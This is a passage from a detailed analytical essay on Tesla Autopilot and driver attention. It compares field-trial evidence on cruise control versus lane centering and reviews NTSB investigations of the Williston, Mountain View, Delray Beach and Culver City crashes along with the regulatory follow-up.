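Mobileye gave a fuller account two days later in a statement reprinted in Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016). It said that in May 2015 Shashua had raised concerns with Musk about hands-free use, and that after a meeting Musk had confirmed that Autopilot would be "hands on". Tesla then released it with a hands-free mode. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate. According to Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016), Tesla said that Mobileye had found out about Tesla's own vision system and tried to force Tesla to stop developing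 it, pay more and keep using Mobileye's products.

Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) reports that Reuters could not verify that the conversations took place and that Mobileye declined to offer more evidence. Mobileye's claims carry some weight because it made them in a securities filing, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. However, it kept working with Tesla for about nine months after the hands-free release, and says it spent that time seeking more control over the project.

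Mobileye also had a reputation to protect, since it supplied 27 carmakers. It complained that Tesla had blamed the camera for the Florida crash before shifting the blame to the radar. Electrek pointed out that Mobileye did not deny Tesla's most serious allegation, that Mobileye had threatened to stop supplying chips for existing cars. Mobileye may have been worried about both safety and losing a customer.

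By its own account, Mobileye opposed hands-free use "without proper and substantial technological restrictions and limitations", but did not object to combining steering with speed control. Krisher (2016), in *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use*, reports that Mobileye had also said its system was never designed to detect crossing traffic. This limitation was a reason to keep Autopilot off roads with junctions, but Tesla had left that to the driver.

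### What version 8.0 changed

Tesla announced version 8.0 on 11 September 2016, three days before Shashua's interview, and sent it to cars on 23 September. Musk said drivers had tended to ignore the audible warnings as they became familiar with the system. Critics had predicted something close to this, that experience with a reliable system would make people less careful.

The NTSB's report gives these timings for the first warning. The version 8.0 timings apply to what Tesla called preferred roads, which included divided highways with crossing traffic.

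| | Version 7.1 | Version 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes, later when following a vehicle | 2 minutes, or 3 when following a vehicle |
| 8 to 45 mph | No warning, except on some curves | 10 minutes |
| Below 8 mph | No warning, except on some curves | No warning |
| Repeated warnings | Driver could keep resetting the sequence | Autosteer locked out after three |

The lockout was the biggest change. The NTSB describes it in one place as lasting an hour or until the driver restarted the car, and in another as lasting for the rest of the trip. Tesla also made the edges of the instrument panel flash to make the first warning harder to miss.

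When Consumer Reports tested the update, the first warning usually came within a minute, though it took longer on highways. Mercedes' system took about as long and had no comparable lockout, while other systems warned drivers after about 15 seconds. Jake Fisher, who ran the magazine's car testing, said Tesla had clearly made improvements.

Version 8.0 still did not meet Consumer Reports' main demand, that the car confirm the driver's hands were on the wheel. Musk said the new version would allow up to three minutes without hands on the wheel when following another car. Tesla also kept the name Autopilot and the "beta" label. Musk now said the label was meant to make drivers less comfortable switching the system on, which is hard to reconcile with the name. The magazine's remaining complaints did not include guidance for owners.

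According to Tesla's manual, the lockout was for drivers who repeatedly ignored the prompts. Drivers could apparently let go again after responding to each one. Someone who touched the wheel for two seconds every three minutes would have their hands on it for about 1% of the trip, and the car would still have no information about where they were looking. NHTSA still described Tesla's driver engagement system as "weak" when it reviewed the evidence behind the December 2023 recall.

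## Field trials of cruise control alone and with lane centering

If Tesla had switched Autosteer off in 2016, its owners would still have had cruise control. To find out whether people watch the road better with cruise control alone than with Autosteer as well, researchers have to film them driving both ways. In the closest thing to a direct test, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 sedans to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The drivers could drive without assistance, use adaptive cruise control alone, or use Pilot Assist, Volvo's system that combines cruise control with lane centering.

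*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the latest paper on the trial, concludes that the drivers paid less attention to the road with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. But the case against combining the functions depends on how Pilot Assist compares with cruise control alone. The detailed figures that Reagan and colleagues published in 2024 allow a rough comparison of the two, based on very little driving.

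### What the cameras recorded

Each participant had about 90 minutes of training, including a highway drive with a researcher, and then used the Volvo in place of their own car. Most had never driven with adaptive cruise control before. The researchers analyzed only the 138.8 hours and about 8,600 miles driven on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph.

Analysts marked when drivers in the video were doing a "visual-manual" task, one that takes the eyes and at least one hand. These tasks included using a phone, pressing controls on the console or steering wheel, eating, drinking, grooming and reading. The analysts separately marked when both hands were off the wheel. They did not track where drivers were looking, so they counted drivers who held a phone while watching the road as distracted, and they missed daydreaming.

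During the trial, Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice without the researchers asking, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The ten drivers in Group A took part before either update. The ten in Group B took part after a June 2017 update that kept lane centering working through more curves, tunnels and exits. The nine in Group C took part after a July 2018 update that made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Volvo said the updates also let drivers steer more before lane centering cut out, a step toward cooperative steering.

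The table gives the share of time that drivers spent on visual-manual tasks, with the hours of driving behind each figure.

| | Manual | Cruise control alone | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% (15.9 h) | 7.6% (2.4 h) | 5.7% (1.6 h) |
| Group A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% (13.6 h) | 9.8% (0.9 h) | 18.8% (1.0 h) |
| Group B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% (14.6 h) | 14.7% (1.3 h) | 7.4% (2.4 h) |
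| Group B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% (9.2 h) | 16.3% (0.8 h) | 24.7% (0.6 h) |
| Group C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% (15.6 h) | 18.7% (7.6 h) | 31.8% (18.0 h) |
| Group C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% (17.1 h) | 17.9% (8.2 h) | 33.7% (7.9 h) |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first two weeks and the last two, while with cruise control alone it rose by about two percentage points. Critics would predict this if trust builds with experience. Group C doesn't fit that pattern, because its drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start.

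### From shares to odds

The researchers compared the modes using odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In its first two weeks, group C was distracted 31.8% of the time with Pilot Assist, so the odds of distraction were 0.318 ÷ 0.682, or 0.47. For manual driving, they were 0.152 ÷ 0.848, or 0.18. The odds ratio is therefore 0.47 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.6.

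The researchers' statistical model, which also accounts for thousands of observations coming from the same few people, gives a ratio of 2.25 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.58). An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. In the comparison of Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks, only group B's interval excludes 1, with a ratio of 3.32 (2.03 to 5.45). The ratios for groups A and C are 1.21 and 1.34.

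No published comparison sets Pilot Assist directly against cruise control, but dividing their odds ratios relative to manual driving gives an estimate. In group A's last two weeks, those ratios were 1.21 for Pilot Assist and 0.60 for cruise control, which gives about 2.0. The result is about 1.7 for group B and 1.5 for group C. So by the end of the trial, drivers in all three groups had higher odds of being distracted with Pilot Assist than with cruise control alone. In the first two weeks, this was true only of group C. The published figures don't include a margin of error for these estimates, and it is probably wide.

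### How much the numbers can bear

Group B's 24.7% comes from 0.6 hours of driving, so it represents about nine minutes of distraction across ten people. Nearly all the distraction was eating, grooming and similar tasks, and the episodes varied widely in length, so a couple of long ones could have moved the figure by several percentage points. The figures for cruise control have the same problem, because groups A and B each used it alone for less than an hour in their last two weeks.

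Group C supplied 25.9 of the 31.5 hours with Pilot Assist, so its figures are the most reliable, but its drivers differed from the others in ways unrelated to the software. They drove more than twice as many highway hours as either of the other groups, and the researchers recruited them under a different rule about commuting. Their training stressed the systems' benefits, whereas groups A and B heard more about the limits. They held a phone during 9.0% of all their driving, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B, although they spent only 0.5% of the time manipulating one.

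The change in training could matter a good deal. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in an Infiniti with adjustable steering assistance. They trained some drivers to expect a lot from it and others to expect little. On public roads, the drivers with high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whether the assistance was set weaker or stronger.

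Drivers in the Volvo trial also chose when to use each system. Carey's *Trust but Verify* describes research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which drivers used assistance more when the highway demanded less of them. Drivers may switch Pilot Assist on because they want to eat, rather than eat because it is on. If so, some of the eating would have happened without it.

Another problem is that some drivers tried Pilot Assist and gave up on it. Suppose a cautious driver is distracted 5% of the time and a relaxed one 20%, and both use the system for an hour in the first two weeks. Together they are distracted 12.5% of the time. If the cautious driver then stops using the system, the figure rises to 20%, although neither driver has become more distracted. In 2024, Reagan and colleagues themselves suggested that drivers who gave up on the system had probably increased the differences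 in the original study of group A.

Group C's results are also relevant to the view that weak monitoring is to blame. Its cars had the most insistent warnings, and its drivers let go of the wheel for only about four seconds at a time with Pilot Assist, compared with 11 seconds for group A's drivers in their last two weeks. Volvo told the researchers that it would expect shorter spells with the new design. Yet group C was the most distracted. The warnings responded to missing hands, so they may have kept drivers' hands near the wheel without affecting where they looked. That would support the case against torque sensing, but it doesn't show how drivers would behave if a camera were checking their gaze.

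### Hands off the wheel, and a confusing correction

In its last two weeks, group A had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 0.6% of the time when driving manually. The odds ratio is 17.4, but the interval is wide (3.44 to 87.9). The group used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in that period, so the 6.2% figure is based on less than four minutes of hands-off driving. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel. Group C's did so 2.0% of the time in the last two weeks, compared with 0.1% in manual driving, with an odds ratio of 8.44 (2.55 to 27.0).

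Analysts had trouble coding the drivers' hand positions. One driver in group C steered with a leg for long stretches, which they counted as steering. They sometimes couldn't tell a knee on the wheel from no contact, because the driver's clothes blended into the dark interior.

The 17-fold figure also appears with a different meaning in a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which presented early results from group A. After IIHS found errors in the coding of the Volvo footage, the researchers recoded all of it and recalculated their results. According to the correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as they had been at the beginning.

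In the 2024 table, the increase over time is 9.55 (2.73 to 33.4), and the 17-fold difference is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. The original article also compared hands-off driving with manual driving and gave a figure of more than 12, so the correction probably mixed up the two comparisons. The correction also says that drivers became more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement. The closest figure in the 2024 table is 3.28 (0.96 to 11.2), which is consistent with no change.

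### Cruise control is not harmless by itself

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers in group A were no more disengaged with cruise control than when driving manually, and sometimes less. Of the later groups, group B had twice the odds of distraction with cruise control as in manual driving during its last two weeks (odds ratio 2.01, interval 1.62 to 2.50). Group C had slightly raised odds at first and no clear difference later.

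The 2020 article originally covered another ten volunteers, who drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control but no combined system. They used cruise control often and, when it was on, were more likely to look at or pick up a phone than when driving manually. This tendency grew substantially as they got used to the system. However, they did not text more and were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel.

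IIHS later removed the Evoque results. It had found no apparent errors in them, but they hadn't gone through the same checks as the Volvo data, so they deserve less weight. Still, they may be a better test of how people behave when cruise control is all they have, because S90 drivers who liked automation could choose Pilot Assist instead. In the original analysis of the S90, only four of the ten drivers used cruise control alone once they knew the systems, and they used it infrequently.

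Simulator research from the 1990s also found overreliance on cruise control alone. Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, describe one of their earlier experiments at the University of Southampton, in which the system failed to detect that the car ahead was braking. A third of the participants hit that car. They also cite a 1995 study of critical situations by Nilsson, in which 80% of the collisions with a stationary queue happened with cruise control engaged. Nilsson blamed drivers' expectations of the system rather than reduced alertness.

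The Infiniti experiment comes close to testing the two arrangements in an emergency. Its weaker steering was meant to represent cruise control with lane-keeping assistance, and its stronger steering a combined system. On a test track, the experimenters made the car drift out of its lane or suddenly revealed a slow vehicle ahead. Russell and colleagues found that neither the strength of the steering nor the training affected how quickly drivers responded. Several drivers in the slow-vehicle test left all the braking to cruise control.

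That is evidence against a large effect of combining the functions, but it doesn't test an important part of the critics' argument, which is that lane centering tempts people to start doing things like texting and watching videos. The experimenters asked everyone to do both during parts of the drive, so they couldn't measure whether lane centering made people more likely to do so by choice.

### Testing automatic steering alone

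The S90 never offered lane centering alone, so separating the effect of steering from that of the combination means going back to the simulator experiment at Leeds. Carsten and colleagues recorded how much of each journey drivers spent with a DVD running:

| | Manual | One function | Both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control added first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Automatic steering added first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

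Adding cruise control to manual driving hardly changed anything, whereas adding automatic steering made a large difference. But when cruise control was added to a car that already steered itself, DVD time rose from 18.0% to 43.7%. The combination therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of steering alone.

The order of the drives could also explain some of that rise. Everyone used both functions last, after about 90 minutes on the same simulated road. The researchers fixed the order to study how people adapt as automation increases. They found no consistent increase in fatigue, but people can get bored without getting sleepy.

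Heart rate, which the researchers used as a sign of effort, gives more support to the steering explanation. In the group that got automatic steering first, it fell from 81 to 74 beats per minute when the car took over the steering. It stayed at about 75 when cruise control came on as well, even though the drivers watched many more DVDs.

Controlling only the speed was also unusually easy on the simulated motorway, because there was rarely a car ahead in the lane and the driver had little to do except stay near 70 mph. In real traffic, a driver using lane centering alone would have to keep checking for brake lights. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much automatic steering alone frees people to do other things.

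Young and Stanton used a design that avoids both problems. Their participants followed a car at 70 mph on a road with oncoming traffic, driving for ten minutes in each of four conditions, in random order: manual, cruise control, automatic steering, and both functions together. According to Carsten and colleagues, workload with cruise control was no different from workload in manual driving, while it was lower with automatic steering and lowest with both functions on.

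This experiment measured workload rather than distraction, and its simulator was much cruder, with a computer monitor for a windscreen and no motion. Steering takes more effort when drivers can't feel the car move, so automating it may have reduced workload more than it would on a road. Still, the results of the two experiments agree reasonably well. Automating steering seems to matter more than automating speed, and automating both seems to have some further effect, so the steering explanation and the combination explanation may each be partly right.

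### Borrowed cars and owned cars

Larger field studies by Virginia Tech had conflicting results. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent cars to 120 drivers around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. The ten cars were of five models, including the Tesla Model S with version 8.0 of its software. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed automated.

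The researchers examined 15-second samples of video. Drivers were doing something besides driving in 66% of the samples with no automation, 62% with one function on, and 60% with both. This slight decline narrowly missed statistical significance. Russell and colleagues contrast the result with earlier test-track research, including GM's, in which drivers looked away from the road more with automated steering.

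However, their count of side tasks was very broad. The most common was talking to a passenger, which people can do while watching the road. The count also included adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel, which happened in 17.7% of samples with both functions on and is partly what a supervising driver should do. Still, drivers busy with a side task had their eyes off the road slightly more with both functions on (13.2% of the time) than with one (11.2%) or none (11.7%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

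The study did not separate automated steering from the combination, though it might have been able to. The researchers put all driving with one function on into a single category, whether the car was controlling speed or steering. At least one of the cars, the Infiniti Q50, could show its steering function as active by itself, so the recordings may contain some real driving with automated steering alone.

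A year later, Virginia Tech researchers compared 120 borrowers with 30 owners of cars with these functions, whom they had observed for about a year. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) reports that the owners had 80% higher odds of doing a visual or manual side task with both functions on than when driving without them. They also looked at such tasks more often and for longer. The borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to take their eyes off the road when driving manually.

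The researchers suggest that the borrowers were still in a "novelty" phase, testing the system and not yet trusting it, while the owners had moved on to routine use and overreliance. This fits groups A and B in the Volvo trial, who became more distracted after two weeks, but not group C, who drove borrowed cars and were distracted from the start. The 2025 paper by Reagan and colleagues suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt sooner.

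The gap between owners and borrowers may have other explanations. The borrowers had received detailed training, whereas the owners had received no formal introduction from the researchers. Virginia Tech also had to insure the borrowers, so it excluded people with poor driving records. And people who choose to buy these systems may be more inclined to rely on them. But the study compared the same owners with and without automation, so their general attitude to distraction can't explain the whole increase.

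The owners are the more relevant group for judging Autopilot, because most people who use a combined system do so in their own car for years. The owners' results also have some support from Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), who found in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* that drivers on public roads looked away for longer when automation was active than when it was available but off.

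In 2024 Reagan and colleagues cited contrary evidence from experiments in which drivers who had used a combined system for six weeks showed a higher workload with it than when driving manually. Supervising the system may have taken effort. But on a simple interstate, though not on a complex one, the drivers' workload with the system had fallen since their first drive, so people may relax mainly where the road seems easy.

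None of these Virginia Tech comparisons shows what owners would do with cruise control alone. The owner study compares using both functions with using neither, so some of the 80% increase could come from cruise control.

### MIT's disagreement about Tesla drivers

MIT researchers have also studied Autopilot, and their results seem to conflict. According to ScienceAlert, a 2021 study found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Of the off-road glances it examined, 22% lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot, compared with 4% without it. Drivers were more likely to make driving-related glances, at the mirrors and side windows, when driving manually. The researchers suggested that drivers may misunderstand Autopilot's limits, and that its good performance reinforces the misunderstanding.

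An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), was much more favorable. It found that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they were attentive enough in practice to deal with the hazards they met. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted quickly in another 4.5%. The researchers found no slow responses and no missed hazards.

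These findings can both be true. A driver may take longer glances at a screen on an empty stretch of highway and still look up before a difficult merge. That would be a sensible way to use Autopilot as long as the driver can anticipate hazards, but it offers little protection against one that appears without warning during a glance.

Elon Musk cited the 2019 study in Autopilot's defense. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* replied that the study fell well short of showing that concerns about the system were unfounded, and criticized it for relying on machine learning while avoiding the human factors. A more specific weakness is that the researchers looked for hazards around moments when Autopilot disengaged, and drivers often disengage it because they have noticed something. If a driver never saw a hazard and avoided a crash because the other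 car moved, there might be no disengagement for the researchers to examine.

The study was also too small to rule out rare lapses. Its drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, 34.8% of their 323,384 total. When researchers find no events in a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about three events per sample of that size. Here that would be one missed hazard every 37,500 miles, even if the method had caught every miss. At that rate, the 130 million Autopilot miles that Tesla cited in 2016 would have included almost 3,500 missed hazards. Most of them need not have caused a crash, but some could have.

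## The fatal crashes at Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

The field trials covered too few miles to be likely to include a driver failing to respond when the system fails, which is what critics fear most. The NTSB investigated four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which this happened with Autopilot on, and three were fatal. Tesla's cars recorded which functions were on and when drivers applied force to the wheel, so investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, but they had far less evidence of where the drivers were looking.

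### Williston, May 2016

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S east on US-27A near Williston, Florida, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer on. The road is a four-lane divided highway with a 65 mph limit, but other traffic can cross it at junctions and driveways. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed him.

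According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and once went almost six minutes without detecting them. It displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. On six of those occasions the driver let the warning continue to the first chime, but never to the second. He seems to have touched the wheel mainly to silence the warnings, for three or four seconds at a time.

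His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph. Neither he nor the car braked. Tesla had designed the emergency braking to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, and nothing in the car's data indicates that it detected the truck. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its own investigation of the crash without finding a defect.

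The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and allowed him to use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

### How the NTSB inferred overreliance

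The investigators could not tell what the driver was doing when he should have seen the truck. They found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol, drugs or a mechanical fault. They also found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage left the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive. They calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond. The truck was turning for only part of that time, but a witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla coming before the turn began and thought the car would need to slow down.

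Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot for almost half an hour with the cruise speed set to 70 mph on a two-lane road with no central divider, where Tesla did not intend drivers to use the system. He had also kept his hands off the wheel for long periods. The NTSB considered this alongside research, including Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. It concluded that his pattern of use indicated both overreliance on the system and a lack of understanding of its limits.

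The NTSB's own criticism of torque sensing, that a driver can touch the wheel without watching the road, weakens part of this inference. A driver can also watch the road without touching the wheel, so the 25 seconds don't show that he was looking elsewhere for the other 36 minutes. His failure to react to a large truck in clear daylight is better evidence of inattention, but it doesn't prove that Autopilot was the cause. He had eight speeding violations in about five years, the last for driving at 64 mph in a 35 mph zone, so he may have taken risks in any car.

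If the Williston driver misunderstood where he could use Autopilot, it was an easy mistake to make. Tesla's manual allowed Autosteer on highways, and NTSB board member Christopher Hart wrote in a statement attached to the report that US-27A is arguably a highway. He added that very few owners read the manual, and that the name Autopilot might lead the public to believe the car needed no attention. He wanted carmakers to build the limits into the system.

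Hart was also troubled that the system's last resort was to stop the car in its lane, and NHTSA had had the same concern about Super Cruise. He asked whether "the entire scenario should be avoided" if there was no "graceful exit" when something went wrong. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined the statement. It goes further than the formal findings, in which the board accepted supervised automation and looked for ways to make it safer.

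### The recommendations of 2017

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo limit their combined systems to the conditions the systems were designed for, and find more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert those who weren't. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had set these limits, and to require reports of crashes and miles driven with the systems on, because crash rates can't be calculated without mileage.

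None of this would have separated steering from speed control. The NTSB treated the crash as a failure of safeguards, although it had no trial showing that better safeguards would keep drivers attentive.

### Mountain View, March 2018

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old man was driving a Model X south on US-101 in Mountain View, California, with both Autopilot functions on. He had set the cruise speed to 75 mph, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*. Where his lane split from an exit lane on the left, a paved triangle called a gore area led to a concrete barrier. The car steered left into the gore, sped up and hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the system did not detect his hands on the wheel as the car crossed the gore. He died of his injuries.

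According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the crash probably happened because Autopilot steered the car into the gore, the area between diverging lanes, "due to system limitations", and the driver did not respond. The NTSB attributed his failure to respond to "distraction likely from a cell phone game application" and overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive.

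At Williston, Autopilot failed to respond to a danger that a truck driver had created, whereas at Mountain View, Autosteer created the danger. Lane centering can therefore introduce hazards that the driver has to catch, and counting only the hazards that a system misses leaves out this part of the risk. A person playing a game while steering by hand could also drift into a barrier, but no system would be steering the car toward it.

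The distraction mattered because the driver could probably have corrected the steering error. He had complained that Autopilot repeatedly veered toward the same spot on earlier trips. The car's data confirmed that this had happened four days before the crash and once several weeks earlier. He had presumably corrected the steering both times.

That history complicates the finding of overreliance. The driver knew about this flaw from experience but was still inattentive when it recurred. He may have lost track of where he was, or he may have expected to notice in time. Either way, it's hard to see how clearer instructions would have helped, since he had already described the problem as precisely as any manual could.

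A third factor, a damaged crash cushion, made the crash deadlier. The cushion was designed to absorb the force of a collision with the end of the barrier, but another crash had flattened it 11 days earlier. The NTSB blamed the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the state's transportation department for slow repairs. The damage affects how much the death shows about overreliance, though it doesn't explain why the car hit the barrier.

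### Delray Beach, March 2019

The second collision with a crossing truck came nearly three years after Williston. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a 50-year-old man was driving a Model 3 south on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck leaving a farm slowed for a stop sign but did not stop, and began crossing the highway at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer at 69 mph, where the speed limit was 55 mph, according to Claims Journal (2019). As at Williston, the car passed under the trailer and lost its roof. The crash killed the driver.

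The driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash. For just under eight of those seconds, the system did not detect his hands on the wheel. Levin (2019), in *Latest fatal Tesla crash involves Autopilot*, reports that the driver apparently wasn't steering during that time. Neither the driver nor the car took any evasive action.

This is too short to fit the explanation that drivers stop watching after a long, uneventful period. If the driver was relying too much on Autopilot, he had probably learned to trust it on earlier trips. He may also have switched it on because he wanted to do something else. A warning to put his hands back on the wheel would hardly have helped, because even the 15-second delay that some rival systems used was nearly twice as long as the time his hands were off it.

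The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It says that a design that "permitted disengagement by the driver" and Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for contributed to the crash. It also criticizes NHTSA for not developing the verification method the NTSB had requested in 2017.

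### Autopilot outside its design conditions

Tesla had relied on drivers to keep Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic, which the system could not reliably detect. After the Williston crash, the NTSB argued that the car itself should prevent Autopilot from operating outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The agency reasoned that a Level 2 system has more limitations than a more highly automated one and so needs such restrictions at least as much.

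This safeguard doesn't depend on getting an inattentive driver to pay attention. With Autosteer unavailable on US-27A and US 441, both men would have had to steer as they approached the trucks, even with cruise control on. Tesla would still have let drivers combine the two functions on freeways, but not on unsuitable roads. Drivers would have lost any benefit that lane centering offered on other highways.

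A restriction by road type would not have prevented the Mountain View crash or a January 2018 collision in Culver City, California, because both happened on freeways. In Culver City, a Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 when that vehicle moved aside to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating the car toward its set speed of 80 mph. The car hit the fire truck at about 31 mph, but nobody was hurt.

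The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that Autopilot had run continuously for the last 13 minutes 48 seconds before the crash. During that time the car detected the driver's hands for 51 seconds, displayed four visual warnings and sounded one chime. It did not detect his hands in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. Because the traffic was slow, the software would have waited ten minutes before warning him again. The only collision warning came half a second before impact.

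The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with a hand resting on his knee and lightly touching the wheel. If so, the torque sensor failed to detect his hand. He also said that Autopilot sometimes switched off when he held the wheel, which gave him a reason to hold it lightly. He had owned the car for six months and told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car didn't fully drive itself. He never saw the fire truck, even though he understood this limitation.

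The NTSB listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash. In the later Culver City crash, it included the design in the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention, his overreliance on the system, and his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against.

### Who acted on the recommendations

By August 2019, every carmaker except Tesla had responded to the recommendation to better detect whether drivers were engaged. They described their existing systems and their efforts to reduce misuse. The NTSB classified their responses as "acceptable" but left the recommendation open, so it was satisfied that they were working on the problem, though they had not necessarily solved it.

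In February 2020, Sumwalt complained that the NTSB had heard nothing from Tesla for 881 days, although the agency asks for a reply within 90 days, according to Engadget's *NTSB chair eviscerates Tesla for inaction over Autopilot concerns* (2020).

Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021 that Tesla still hadn't responded. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* reports that the other five carmakers had outlined the steps they were taking. Homendy also objected that Tesla was letting customers test its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads before fixing the problems behind the three fatal crashes, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

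After the Culver City crash, Tesla shortened the wait before a warning at low speeds from ten minutes to two. In a statement to Fortune (2019), it said that Autopilot repeatedly reminded drivers to pay attention and barred them from using it when they ignored the warnings. Tesla also repeated its 2016 claim that Autopilot drivers were safer than those "operating without assistance", this time citing billions of miles.

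These changes addressed how long a driver could go without touching the wheel. They did not give the car a better way to tell whether the driver was watching the road, or keep Autosteer off roads with crossing traffic. Tesla's failure to reply to the NTSB matters less than the Delray Beach crash, which happened about 18 months after the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict where the system worked.

NHTSA had the power to press Tesla but declined to do what the NTSB asked. In a June 2020 letter, NHTSA (2020) called the goal of verifying carmakers' limits "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". A system's design conditions can include weather, light, traffic and speed as well as road type. Systems also differ between carmakers and change with software updates, while US law requires safety standards to be objective and practicable. The agency also couldn't easily use a closed track to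 test a car that allows its system to work only on mapped roads.

These objections are reasonable against a single test that covers every condition, but weaker against a check of road type alone, which was the condition that mattered at Williston and Delray Beach. An inspector could drive onto a highway with junctions and see whether Autosteer would start. The NTSB replied in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) that Level 2 cars could already determine whether a road was suitable.

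NHTSA also argued that a driver using a Level 2 system must remain fully engaged and is responsible for managing changing conditions. But the NTSB had asked for safeguards because drivers often failed to do this. NHTSA added that it saw no need at that time for a defect investigation of Autopilot, a position it later reversed. It continued its research on driver monitoring and said it would consider what to do after finishing it.

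There was still no federal requirement for driver monitoring in April 2026, when NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to make it compulsory in new Level 2 cars. The NTSB wanted systems that warn drivers about repeated short glances away and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It made this request after investigating fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which monitors drivers with a camera. It also closed its 2017 recommendations on crash data and mileage reports, and recorded NHTSA's and the transportation department's action on them as unacceptable.

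### What cruise control alone might have changed

The NTSB did not investigate whether these drivers would have been looking at the road with only cruise control on. The answer can only be inferred, and it seems to differ from crash to crash.

The argument is strongest for the Mountain View crash. Without Autosteer, the system could not have steered the car into the gore, and the driver would have found it much harder to play a game on his phone. But this is more an argument against automatic steering than against combining it with speed control. Lane centering alone could have made the same steering error, although a driver working the pedals might have been more likely to notice.

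Without Autosteer, the driver at Williston would have had to steer by hand for the whole trip. Research on steering suggests that he would have looked at the road and corrected his course at least every few seconds, which would have given him several chances to see the truck. The highway was nearly straight for miles, so he might have been able to look away for longer than usual, but it seems unlikely that he would have missed the truck entirely. Cruise control would not have braked for the truck, so he would have had to avoid it himself.

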